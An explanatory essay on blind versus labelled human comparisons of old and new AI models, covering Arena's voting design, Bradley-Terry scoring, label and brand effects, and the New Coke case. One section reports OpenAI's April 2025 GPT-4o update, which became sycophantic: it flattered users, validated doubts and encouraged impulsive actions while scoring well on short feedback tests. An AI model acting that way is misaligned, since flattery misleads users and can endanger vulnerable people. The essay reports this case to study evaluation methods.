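# Blind and labelled comparisons of old and new AI models

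## How blind and labelled comparisons work

In a blind comparison of AI models, a person reads two answers to the same request, each from a different model, and picks the better one without knowing which model wrote which. In a labelled comparison, the person sees each model's name or version first. Developers use these tests to find out whether people prefer the model they already use and know (the incumbent) or the newer model offered in its place (the successor). They ask people because many requests to a chatbot, such as for a condolence letter, have no single correct answer to mark against.

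The result is usually a preference share, which is the percentage of judgments that favour a given model. A tie counts as half a vote for each model.

### How Arena takes a vote

The best-known blind comparison runs on a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now goes by the name Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the original design. The current instructions, in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), keep its outline:

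1. The visitor types a prompt. The site sets no questions of its own, so people bring whatever they happen to want done.
2. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
3. The visitor votes. In the original design the options are A, B, "tie" and "both are bad", and a visitor who cannot decide may first go on chatting with the same two models.
4. The site shows both names, and draws new models for the next prompt.

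Chiang and colleagues had voters compare pairs of answers instead of marking each answer out of ten, because they could not expect a crowd of strangers to share one grading standard. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier for voters than scoring each one.

A developer can enter a model's successor on Arena before launch. Under Arena's ranking policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the unreleased model appears under an anonymous label. Arena shares the result privately with the developer once the model's rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

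### Votes that give the name away

Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names does not guarantee anonymity, because a visitor can ask "What is your name?" and the model may well answer. A visitor who then votes may be judging the company behind the model. The recorded vote would not show this, so the site has to find such conversations and discard their votes.

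Chiang and colleagues used a list of keywords to remove conversations that contained the name of a model, such as GPT or Claude, or of a company, such as OpenAI. This would also remove a question about OpenAI's history. Arena strengthened its detection in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). An AI classifier now flags conversations in which the user tries to extract the model's identity, and the site drops them. These conversations account for less than 4% of all votes. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents that operate computers, similarly excludes any contest in which text visible to the judge named a model, because the vote was not blind. Such filters check only what users and models type. They cannot detect a voter who recognises a model by its writing style, so separate evidence is needed to establish whether the models stay anonymous.

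Arena also offers a labelled comparison, called Side by Side, in which visitors choose two models by name, see the names throughout, and may vote. Arena keeps these votes for research and leaves them out of its public rankings. If two models' preference shares differ between the blind mode and Side by Side, the names may not fully explain the difference, because Side by Side visitors pick the pair themselves. Someone who chooses to compare an incumbent with its successor may already have a view of them, and probably brings different prompts from a visitor who accepts whatever pair the site draws.

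A third mode, Direct, gives the visitor one named model and no vote. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of these sessions into blind contests between two randomly drawn models, and since May the votes have counted. Arena found that these votes were biased towards models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat, and now corrects for this statistically. Arena does not give a cause in its changelog. An answer in the same style as the earlier replies may fit the conversation better, or users might guess which organisation's model wrote it and stay loyal.

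Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes in the company's chat application. Users choose between two unnamed answers, one always from the model they were just talking to and the other from a challenger. After the vote, the application shows the models' names and encourages the user to switch to the winner. Of the public systems described here, this is the closest to a blind test of an incumbent, though the user may have started using the incumbent only minutes earlier.

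### Four designs and the question each one answers

Suppose a developer collects a fixed set of answer pairs from an old model and its replacement, and shows them to several large, randomly drawn groups of raters. The figures below are invented.

In the blind comparison, one group judges the answers without seeing the models' names and prefers the successor's 55% of the time. This measures which answers people like better based on the text alone.

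Another group sees the same answers under their true names, and the successor's share drops seven points to 48%. This labelled comparison measures which model people favour when they know what they are choosing, as they do when they pick a model from a menu in an app. Since only the labels differ between the groups, the drop comes from the labels. The change in preference share caused by the name alone is called the label effect.

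It is still unclear what "the name alone" did. Raters may distrust this particular successor, or any label at all may make people read less closely, which would pull a real lead back towards 50% or make the result noisier. A swapped-label comparison can help distinguish these explanations by showing a further group the successor's answers under the incumbent's name and the incumbent's answers under the successor's. If raters now prefer the successor's answers 62% of the time, the seven-point effect has followed the name to the other text. If they prefer them 48% of the time again, it made no difference which name was on which answer, and the presence of labels caused the shift. To run this comparison, the developer has to misinform the raters.

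*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) gives the clearest illustration among these sources, but its judges were AI models, so it shows only how the design works. It compared the same texts with no label, with true labels and with false ones. In one comparison, Claude's text scored 60% under its true label and 18.48% under the label "Gemini". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) objects to experiments with real model names because a shift in the scores could reflect a judge's preference for itself or merely the name's reputation. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a study of human users, because they have no text of their own in the comparison and the name's reputation is what the developer wants to measure.

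In the remaining design, each user works with one named model for a while and then rates it, instead of comparing two answers. This shows whether people are satisfied with the product in use, including things a single exchange hides, such as how the model handles a fifth correction in a row. The weakness is that users have no second answer on the screen, so they rate the model against a remembered standard that shifts over time.

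*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 blind votes cast on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. The rise also appeared within the same voter over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain it. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people had become harder to please but still ranked the two answers the same way.

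This study used blind pairs, but its finding probably also applies to ratings of a single named model, because "both are bad" is the closest thing to an absolute rating that Arena collects. If so, a developer who compares last year's ratings of the old model with this year's ratings of the new one is holding the new model to a stricter standard. Randomly assigning users to one model or the other during the same weeks removes the problem.

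### From votes to scores

With two models and one pile of votes, the preference share is all the developer needs. A ranking of many models needs more, because they do not all face the same opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that a simple average of win rates ignores how strong those opponents were. Arena and Scale AI both use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives every model a single score. If *p* is the probability that a rater prefers model A to model B, and *a* and *b* are the two scores, then

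ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* − *b*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. The odds depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the odds unchanged. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

Take a successor with a preference share of 52.5%. The odds are 52.5 to 47.5, or 1.105, and the natural logarithm of 1.105 is about 0.10. That is the gap in Bradley-Terry scores. Rankings usually print it on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To convert, take the logarithm to base 10 and multiply by 400:

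400 × log₁₀(1.105) ≈ 17 points

A lead of 17 points is small, since it means that the successor wins only 21 of every 40 votes, or 52.5%. The gap between the first and second models on Scale AI's ranking of September 2025 was 19 points, which converts to a predicted share of just under 53%. Leads of this size also take many votes to establish. With 1,000 independent votes between two evenly matched models, chance alone moves the share by up to about three percentage points in either direction (the usual 95% range), which is more than the successor's 2.5-point margin over an even split. The developer would need roughly 1,500 votes to reduce the margin of error to 2.5 points.

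The method is useful because it can compare two models that were never matched against each other. If A leads B by 0.10 and B leads C by 0.10, the method predicts that A leads C by 0.20, which means A would win about 55% of the votes between them. This matters a good deal for old and new versions of one product, because Arena may retire a model from its contests when a more recent one in the same series exists. The ranking can then compare the two versions through opponents they had in common.

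That chain holds only if one score describes a model against every opponent and over the whole period. Singh and colleagues, some of whom had entered their own models on Arena, found that the site had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcement, and showed that such removals can break the assumptions behind the scores. If votes on the old model come mostly from one year and votes on the new one from the next, with different prompts, a small gap between their scores is weak evidence about which one people would choose. A direct comparison on the same prompts is better evidence, and the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores is then the preference share converted to another scale.

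### What moves the vote

A vote records which answer the rater chose, but not why. The choice can depend on the answer's content, its style, and what the rater believes about its source.

An answer's content includes whether its facts are right, whether its code runs and whether it addresses the question. Content affects a vote only as far as the rater notices it. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of contests again, still without seeing the models' names, and check the claims with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per contest. Ordinary voters had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the older GPT-3.5-Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the two students who checked preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A blind vote can therefore understate an improvement in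 accuracy.

Style means tone, length and formatting, and a model's native style is the one it uses when nobody instructs it otherwise. In Scale AI's data, an answer 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other answer won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The longer answers may also have had more content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of style. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running Chatbot Arena, added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry fit to estimate preferences as if the answers were equal in both. This adjustment is called style control.

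Belief about the source covers everything the rater associates with the name, such as the maker's reputation, recent news, and good or bad experience with the incumbent. Hiding the name removes the most direct way these beliefs can affect the vote, but it does not remove a preference for familiar prose. The two effects are separable, at least in AI judges. When researchers showed eight AI judges which model had written each of a set of medical answers, the judges' bias towards their own model's answers was only about eight percent smaller than with the names hidden, according to *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

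Raters can also form beliefs during the test. Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even though both models were anonymous. The company guesses that users took the delay as a sign of more careful thought.

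## The case for hiding the model's name

A developer choosing between an old model and its replacement needs to know which one writes better answers. Supporters of blind comparisons argue that showing a model's name lets its reputation influence how people rate its answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) argue that any evaluation based on users' judgments should either hide the models' identities or measure users' expectations beforehand. They base this on an experiment in which a misleading description of a chatbot still affected people's ratings after they had used it. They extend the warning to the votes behind Arena's rankings, but this goes beyond their evidence, because their participants all saw a model's name and Arena's voters do not.

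A name can distort a judgment in at least four ways.

### Expectation

People tend to notice what they expect. If a developer announces that its new model explains things more clearly than the old one, a user who compares two equally good explanations of a mortgage may find the new model's clearer because they are looking for clarity.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, showed that this can happen even when there is no real difference to notice. They gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI system would adjust the difficulty to suit them, for instance by analysing their webcam image. No such system existed. Participants expected to do better with the AI's help. In the experiment where each person worked both with and without the supposed AI, participants also rated their performance higher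 with it, although their error rate did not change significantly.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar pattern with chatbots. They asked 365 people to choose between two versions of a chatbot, one with five stars for performance and one with three. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for both. Among the 173 participants who also saw energy ratings, those who picked the three-star version were less satisfied afterwards, with a median score of 5.33, against 6.00 for those who picked the five-star version. Because participants chose their own version, the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who made each choice.

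Warning raters about hype may not solve the problem. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants kept high expectations of a sham AI even when the description of it was negative.

Withholding the name until later seems to work better, at least with beer. In *Try It, You'll Like It*, visitors to a pub tasted ordinary beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Those who learned about the vinegar before tasting liked that beer less than those who never learned. Those who learned after tasting, but before stating a preference, did not like it significantly less. Knowing beforehand apparently changed the experience of drinking, not just the verdict. With text, a rater who learns the models' names after reading can go back and reread, so it is safer to reveal them only after the vote, as Arena and Scale AI do.

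### Halo

A halo effect occurs when a good reputation in one area raises ratings in an unrelated one. For example, if the incumbent is known for excellent computer code, a rater comparing its condolence letter with the successor's may give the incumbent's letter the benefit of the doubt, even though skill at coding is no evidence of tact. The successor has had no time to build a similar reputation. This differs from expectation because nobody told the rater that the incumbent's letter would be tactful.

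*Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) describes a related result from the 1990s. People judged a television set that showed only news to be more trustworthy and competent than a "generalist" set that showed the same news.

A label can raise some ratings and lower others. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites research by Langer and colleagues in which the label "AI" made a system seem more competent than labels such as "computer" did. In some settings, the "AI" label also made the system seem less fair and less trustworthy.

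### Demand characteristics

Demand characteristics are the cues in a study that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. Many participants then try to help. If a product manager asks a customer to compare "our current model" with "the new one we've been working on", the customer knows which choice would please her.

In *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore: 200 students at an elite science institute and 250 auto rickshaw drivers. In the first experiment, 200 of the men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, presented in random order. The interviewer said that one phone used "my new player" and asked for an honest opinion on which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

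The interviewer's player won 103 votes and the other player won 41, while 56 men saw no difference. If each tie counts as half a vote for each player, the interviewer's player got 65.5% of the vote, whereas identical videos should give about 50%.

The ratio varied with the interviewer and the respondents. Students questioned by a local interviewer preferred her player by 24 votes to 14, a gap that chance could explain. Drivers questioned by a foreign interviewer through a translator preferred hers by 35 to 7. Dell and colleagues could not tell how much of the larger gap came from the difference in social status and how much from the translator's presence.

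In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. The interviewer now claimed the worse video as her own. For comparison, other participants watched the same two videos without the interviewer claiming either.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the worse video when the interviewer claimed neither | Preferred the worse video when the interviewer claimed it |
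|---|---|---|
| Students, foreign interviewer | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 4 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 4 of 50 | 27 of 50 |

*The 4 of 50 in both rows for drivers is the same comparison group.*

Of the 50 drivers in the bottom row, 27 preferred the worse video, 19 preferred the better one and 4 saw no difference. That lead is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that these drivers favoured the worse video. But the increase from 4 to 27 in the number who preferred the worse video is far too large to be chance. An interviewer who relied on these drivers' answers would not have discovered which video was better.

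The participants seemed sincere. After watching two identical videos, one student praised "the newer version which you have coded" for looking smoother and less pixelated. Dell and colleagues concluded that people believed the interviewer's player was better and found reasons to support that belief. Asking raters to be honest, as the interviewers did, is therefore not enough to prevent this bias.

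These ratios probably overstate the problem for online comparisons of AI models, where the rater never meets the tester. The script also called the player "new", not just "mine", and Ma and colleagues found that the word "new" alone can attract votes. Still, a developer that labels the successor "our most advanced model" makes its preference fairly clear. Raters cannot favour the developer's preferred model if they do not know which answer it wrote. Anyone running the session should not know either, because their tone could give it away.

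### Loyalty to a familiar product

Someone who has used the old model every day for a year may see its name beside a travel plan and choose that plan without reading the new model's closely. They may be attached to the old model, or resent a replacement they did not ask for, as many GPT-4o users did when OpenAI launched GPT-5.

In a 1964 experiment, beer drinkers no longer preferred their favourite brands once they tasted the beers without labels. If a user's preference for the old model also disappears when its name is hidden, the user preferred the product rather than that particular answer. The comparison with beer is imperfect, though, because a loyal user may recognise the old model by its style.

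### Why a fixed discount does not work

The four mechanisms can favor different models, so a developer can't show the names and then correct for their effect by subtracting a fixed number of points from the successor's preference share. Demand characteristics usually help the successor, because the developer wants to launch it. Loyalty to the old model helps that model, while loyalty to the company may help both. A halo helps whichever model has the better reputation.

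Expectations can raise or lower people's ratings of the same model. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michalco and colleagues showed people positive reviews before they played a video game. The reviews raised players' ratings if the game lived up to them, but lowered the ratings if it disappointed. Morabito and colleagues likewise found that people who had read an inflated description of a chatbot thought less of it after using it, while those who had read an overly modest description thought more of it. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how long people use a model before they rate it.

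Subtracting a fixed discount from labelled results can mislead a developer. Suppose users prefer a new model 50% of the time in a blind comparison and 56% in a labelled one, so the developer concludes that names add six points. The next new model gets 54% in a labelled comparison. The developer subtracts six points, gets 48% and keeps the old model. But this time users were attached to the old model, and the names lowered the new model's share by three points. Its blind share would have been 57%. To find the right discount for each release, the developer would have to run a blind comparison, which would already provide the figure it wanted.

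Showing the models' names could mislead the developer even if the average label effect were zero. The names might raise the successor's share by eight points among new customers and lower it by eight among long-standing ones. The total would stay the same, but the developer would wrongly conclude that the two groups liked different answers.

### Fairness and incentives

Visible names also put little-known models at a disadvantage. To win, a small company's model has to overcome a famous competitor's reputation as well as its answer. If it loses, fewer people try it, and it has less chance to build a reputation. Labels had a similar effect in a drinks test, where people preferred Perrier to Old Fashioned Seltzer only when they could see the labels. Klesel and Messer avoided this problem by giving both of their chatbots the same invented name, Gregale.

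The incentive argument is that if names affect scores, a company that knows how the test works can raise its score through marketing without improving the model. Von Felten and colleagues study a version of this called AI washing, in which a company exaggerates the role of AI in a product. They had 28 students do the same clicking task three times with an ordinary computer mouse, and twice falsely claimed that AI was assisting the mouse. On a seven-point scale, the students' expected performance averaged about 5.6 with the supposed AI and 3.6 without it.

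After using the mouse, however, the students neither rated it as significantly easier to use nor performed significantly better. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simple claim that hype raises scores. A sample of 28 could easily miss a small effect, and some students told the interviewer that the mouse had felt smoother or faster with AI. Hype may also have more influence on ratings of a chatbot's contract summary, because people often cannot tell whether the summary is correct, whereas they can see at once whether a click has hit its target.

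Morabito and colleagues think overselling can backfire, because people were more impressed by models that exceeded their expectations. If so, a developer might raise its model's score by promising less, and the score would still depend partly on marketing.

Developers can still win votes in blind comparisons in other ways, such as by making their models write longer answers, which Scale AI's users tended to prefer. But this at least changes the answers their customers receive.

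### Preferred answers and adopted products

Supporters of blind comparisons accept that people may not go on to use the product that gave the winning answer. People also choose a product for its price, speed, privacy and features, or because they trust the company.

An experiment by Klesel and Messer shows how much people's choices can differ from the results of a blind comparison. When participants saw only the chatbots' performance ratings, 4.7% chose the one with three stars over the one with five. When they also saw that the three-star chatbot used much less energy, 39.3% chose it. The same model wrote both chatbots' answers, so a blind comparison should have come out about even in either case and could not have predicted the change. A developer that wants to forecast how many customers will switch to a new model therefore needs other evidence as well.

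### The objection that blinding is artificial

If the newer model wins a labelled comparison, its answers may be better, or its name may have helped. Hiding the name makes the second explanation much less likely. Critics object that people hardly ever use a chatbot without knowing its name, so a blind comparison tests an unrealistic situation. Supporters reply that this artificial setup lets them isolate the effect of the answers.

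Kosch and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine. Patients may feel better simply because they expect a treatment to work, so researchers compare a new drug with an inactive pill and credit the drug only with the additional improvement. This comparison is useful even though patients outside the trial usually know what they are taking. The benefit of expectation is real, but an inactive pill could provide it too, so it is no reason to choose that drug. Similarly, a respected name would also make a worse model seem better if the company released it under that name. A developer deciding which model deserves the name needs to exclude this effect.

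The parallel with drug trials is imperfect because a drug and an inactive pill can look identical, whereas two models' answers usually differ in ways readers can see. Kosch and colleagues note that participants in technology studies can often tell which system they are using.

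## The case for testing models under their names

People form their opinion of a chatbot over months of use. Supporters of labelled comparisons argue that a test should include this experience, because a release will affect existing users. A blind vote on one pair of answers leaves out the trust, habits and attachment they have built up.

Trust can be a sensible reason to choose an answer. Suppose a user has found that the incumbent gets 95% of tax questions right, and guesses that the successor gets 85% right. The models now disagree on a question the user can't check, and exactly one of them is correct. If the models make mistakes independently, the probability that the incumbent is the correct one is

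(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 0.77

If the names were hidden, the user could judge only by the wording. Part of the label effect may therefore be good reasoning rather than bias. But the 85% is a guess, and a developer that has measured the successor's accuracy has no reason to rely on it.

Habit matters because people learn which instructions a particular model tends to ignore and write their prompts accordingly. Those prompts can stop working well with a successor, even one that gives better answers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and then restored it. Afterwards, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work. He also said users were more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

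Judging one answer better than another is different from adopting a product, which means continuing to use it for your own purposes, at its price and instead of the alternatives. Someone who asks 20 questions a day and prefers the successor's answer 55% of the time would like the new answer better on eleven questions and the old one better on nine. That small gain may not be worth rewriting all their prompts.

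### New Coke

The best-known example of this problem is the Coca-Cola Company's decision in 1985 to change the formula of its main product, whose lead over its chief competitor had been shrinking for 15 years. The company had tested the new flavour on more than 190,000 people in 25 cities in the United States and Canada between 1981 and 1984, according to Time's *Fiddling with the Real Thing*. In blind tests, the new drink beat the old one by 55% to 45%.

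Showing the name would not have stopped the launch, though people often tell this story as a warning against blind tests. Coca-Cola also ran a labelled test, in which the same people preferred the new drink by 61% to 39%, a wider margin than in the blind test. The Los Angeles Times' *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula* reported only that they knew they were drinking Coke, so they may not have known which sample was the familiar recipe.

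According to Qualtrics, a survey software company, Coca-Cola did not tell tasters that it would sell only one of the two drinks, and so never asked whether they would give up the original. This account is secondhand, but it fits the secrecy of the project, because telling thousands of tasters that the old drink would be withdrawn would have made the plan public.

The company did have some warning. When researchers asked tasters whether they would buy the new drink if it were Coca-Cola, most said yes, but about 10% to 12% were angry at the idea and said they might stop drinking Coke.

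Coca-Cola launched the new formula on April 23, 1985, and stopped making the old one that week. Sales were initially 8% higher than a year earlier. But by June the company was receiving 1,500 calls a day on its consumer hotline, up from 400 before the change, according to Coca-Cola's *New Coke*. Some people filled their basements with the old drink, and one man in San Antonio bought $1,000 worth. On July 11, after 79 days, the company announced that the original would return as Coca-Cola Classic and be sold alongside the new version. The Los Angeles Times' *Wonderful to Be Loved Again* (1985) reported that executives admitted misjudging the public's attachment to the original, and it also cited weak sales as a reason for the reversal.

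The taste tests may still have measured taste correctly. Even in the labelled test, 39% of people preferred the old drink, which is more than enough to produce a large number of hotline complaints. A preference share also gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. If most customers slightly prefer a new product but one in ten would leave over it, the product can win the test and still lose the company money.

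The New Coke case therefore suggests that a developer planning to withdraw a model should find out how people feel about losing it. Showing people the models' names is not enough to find this out if they think both models will remain available.

### Cola with and without the brand

An experiment that Sam McClure, Read Montague and colleagues published in 2004 provides better evidence that a name can change a preference. They recruited 67 people, according to Scientific American, and gave them Coke and Pepsi without labels. The tasters split about evenly between the two. A later review, *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, reports that the tasters' choices had no significant correlation with the brand they had said they preferred.

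In the next part, participants chose between two cups of Coke, only one of which was labelled. Lowenberg (2008) reports in *Neuro-Cola*, from a talk by McClure, that they preferred the labelled cup 73% of the time. When the researchers did the same with Pepsi, the label made no significant difference. A developer therefore can't assume that its own model's name has an effect just because another company's does.

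The researchers also scanned participants' brains. The hippocampus, which helps people recall memories, was more active when participants knew they were drinking Coke than when they drank it unlabelled. So was the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in cognitive control. McClure concluded that preference comes from two systems working together, one for taste and one for cultural information such as brand loyalty.

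Supporters of labelled tests take this to mean that the brand is part of what people enjoy. Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin (2008), in *The Sense and Nonsense of Consumer Product Testing*, argue that blind taste tests can mislead companies, because people's experience of a drink also depends on cues such as its name and packaging. They cite New Coke as an example of the damage this can do. They recommend deliberately adding or changing such cues and measuring the effect of each, because people often don't know what influenced them and so can't explain it in a survey.

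Supporters of blind comparisons can accept the 73% figure and still call it a distortion, because the label created a preference between identical drinks.

The experiment is weaker evidence about attachment, which is central to the case for labelled tests. In *Does Taste Matter?* (Kühn and Gallinat, 2013), participants drank the same cola mixture under different brand names. A strong brand name increased activity in a part of the brain associated with reward, and the effect was larger in people who seldom drank cola. Kühn and Gallinat suggest that less experienced consumers may rely more on brands. If that also applies to AI models, a large label effect could come from new users who know a model only by reputation, and it would be weak evidence of loyalty among long-standing users.

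### How far the comparison with cola goes

The launch of New Coke resembles a model release. Coca-Cola replaced a product that people had drunk for years, and it relied on taste tests that were much briefer than its customers' experience would be. Critics of such tests point out that a sweet drink can be pleasant for a few sips but cloying by the end of the can. Similarly, a chatbot's enthusiasm may be charming in one answer but tiresome after a month.

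One answer from a chatbot is a poor sample of the model, because answers vary with the request and can differ even when the same person repeats a prompt. Cola taste tests avoid this problem, since a can of Coke tastes much the same every time. The variation in answers strengthens the case for testing models over a longer period. It also gives a model's name a use that a cola label lacks, since users who see the name can recall how reliable the model's earlier answers were.

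People also use chatbots for tasks that have right and wrong answers. Someone might take a dangerous dose of a medicine because a model they trust suggested it, whereas the participants who preferred the labelled Coke risked no harm. For such tasks, customer satisfaction is not a sufficient reason to release a model, whether or not the testers saw its name.

A model's name is also a less stable label than a cola brand. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name in roughly its first year. A user who sees "GPT-4o" beside an answer may be thinking of a version that no longer exists.

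### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of those updates shows that a model can pass a short test and still cause trouble in everyday use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company ran A/B tests with a small number of users before releasing an update. OpenAI looked at how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product.

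The results were positive, and so were most of OpenAI's automated evaluations. But some expert testers, who spent a lot of time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the favourable data outweighed their impressions and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It withdrew the update because the behaviour was unpleasant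 and could be dangerous, for example to people with mental health problems.

The A/B tests missed this partly because they measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional training signal. Since the tests relied on similar feedback, a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

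This is good evidence against relying on a short test, but weak evidence for showing names. Users objected to how the model behaved, not to an unfamiliar label, since it was still called GPT-4o and OpenAI had not announced a new version. People in the A/B test would have learned from a label such as "GPT-4o, April update" that something had changed, but not that the model would flatter them. These tests also tracked how people used ChatGPT, so they were more than blind votes on single answers.

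The expert testers' doubts offer some support for testing models through longer, open-ended use. But these testers had experience designing models and knew OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, so ordinary users given the same time might not have noticed a problem. OpenAI also did not say how many users disliked the update. Some complained about "cartoonish" flattery, according to VentureBeat, but others may have enjoyed it.

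### What a labelled result leaves unclear

If a successor loses a labelled comparison in its first week, the developer can't tell how long the dislike will last. Some users may miss the incumbent for years, while others may just be annoyed by the change and prefer the successor a month later. Platformer expected the backlash against GPT-5 to subside before long. Coca-Cola's executives had expected the same of the protests against New Coke, but the complaints kept coming until they restored the old drink after 79 days, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted the new one after a year.

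The developer could repeat the labelled comparison after a month or two, but it would have to keep track of the users who leave. Suppose that at launch 40 of 100 users prefer the successor and 60 prefer the incumbent, and that 20 of those 60 then cancel their subscriptions. The share of users who prefer the successor rises from 40% to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The developer also can't tell from a poor labelled result what to fix. If the answers are worse, it should improve the model. If the answers are fine but people distrust the name, it may need to explain the release better. If people mainly resent losing the old model, it could keep both available, as Coca-Cola eventually did. Asking users for their reasons may not settle the matter, because people often don't know what shaped their preference, as Raghubir and colleagues argue.

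Even lasting attachment is not always a good reason to keep a model. If people become attached to a chatbot because it agrees with everything they say, a labelled comparison may favour it over a more honest successor. The comparison would correctly show that customers want to keep the old model, but the developer would still have to decide whether to offer it.

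## How far a name moves judgments, and in which direction

The choice between blind and labelled tests depends partly on how much a label changes people's judgments. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which everyone used the same system but heard different things about it.

Early experiments of this kind used games and social media feeds. Klesel and Messer recount how Denisova and Cairns told players that a game contained an AI that adapted to them. The game had no such AI, but the players had a better experience. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with their social media feed when they had a setting that supposedly controlled it, even if the setting did nothing. Pataranutaporn and colleagues later described an AI system as caring, manipulative or neutral, and the description changed what people thought of the system and how they interacted with it.

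Those descriptions specified what benefit or behaviour to expect. With a label such as "new", people have to decide for themselves what improvement to expect.

### Identical products marked "old" and "new"

Ma and colleagues tested that label on 48 people. Each participant compared four pairs of products: two mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in their label, "old" or "new". The researchers varied which design carried which label, which product people tried first and where each appeared, so a nicer colour could not systematically help the "new" product.

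In the pair with the strongest result, 77% of participants (about 37 of the 48) preferred the product marked "new". The label effect was 27 percentage points, measured from an even split. On the Elo scale, that would be a lead of about 210 points, more than ten times the gap between the top two models on Scale AI's ranking.

Chance alone would very rarely produce 37 votes out of 48 between identical products. But with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 63% to 87%.

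The 77% is also the highest of four results, and the chatbots' share may have been lower. The highest of several results tends to be an overestimate, because chance has usually helped the top pair. A developer should therefore treat 27 points as the upper end of the label's effect in this experiment, not as a forecast for a chatbot.

The ratings are less clear for chatbots than for search engines. People rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher than the "old" one. With chatbots, they rated the version they preferred up to 11.6% higher, whichever label it carried. This is weak evidence about the label, because people tend to rate the product they prefer higher, whatever their reason for preferring it.

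One possible reason is that two conversations with the same chatbot can go differently. If it misunderstands a question in the first conversation and answers well in the second, a participant could reasonably prefer the second version, even though the software is identical. Such luck would help the "old" chatbot as often as the "new" one, so it would move the vote closer to an even split.

The label had a modest effect on people's performance as well as their opinions. They missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and had error rates up to 7.2% lower on the "new" keyboard. Perhaps they took more care with a product they believed to be better.

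Ma and colleagues also measured how inclined each participant was to adopt new technology. This inclination was related to how well people performed, but it did not stop the label from affecting their judgments. A developer therefore can't rely on recruiting technically confident raters to avoid this effect.

Ma and colleagues report a similar effect in medical research, where a treatment usually seems more effective when researchers present it as a new experimental drug than when they use it as the comparison. AI models take both roles, first as the new model and later as the old one. If people favour a model because it is labelled new, it will look better than it should against its predecessor and worse than it should against its successor. A developer that relied on labelled tests could then see an improvement at every release even if the answers never changed.

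### True and false version names

Most users see a real name such as GPT-5 instead of the word "new". Morabito and colleagues tested real names with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Anthropic models (an older, a middle and a newer Claude). Each of their 162 participants read a page introducing one model, then used either that model or another from the same family.

A third of the participants read about the model they were going to use. Another third were "oversold" and read about a more capable model than the one they got. For example, someone might have read about GPT-5 and then used GPT-3.5. The remaining third were "undersold" and read about a less capable model.

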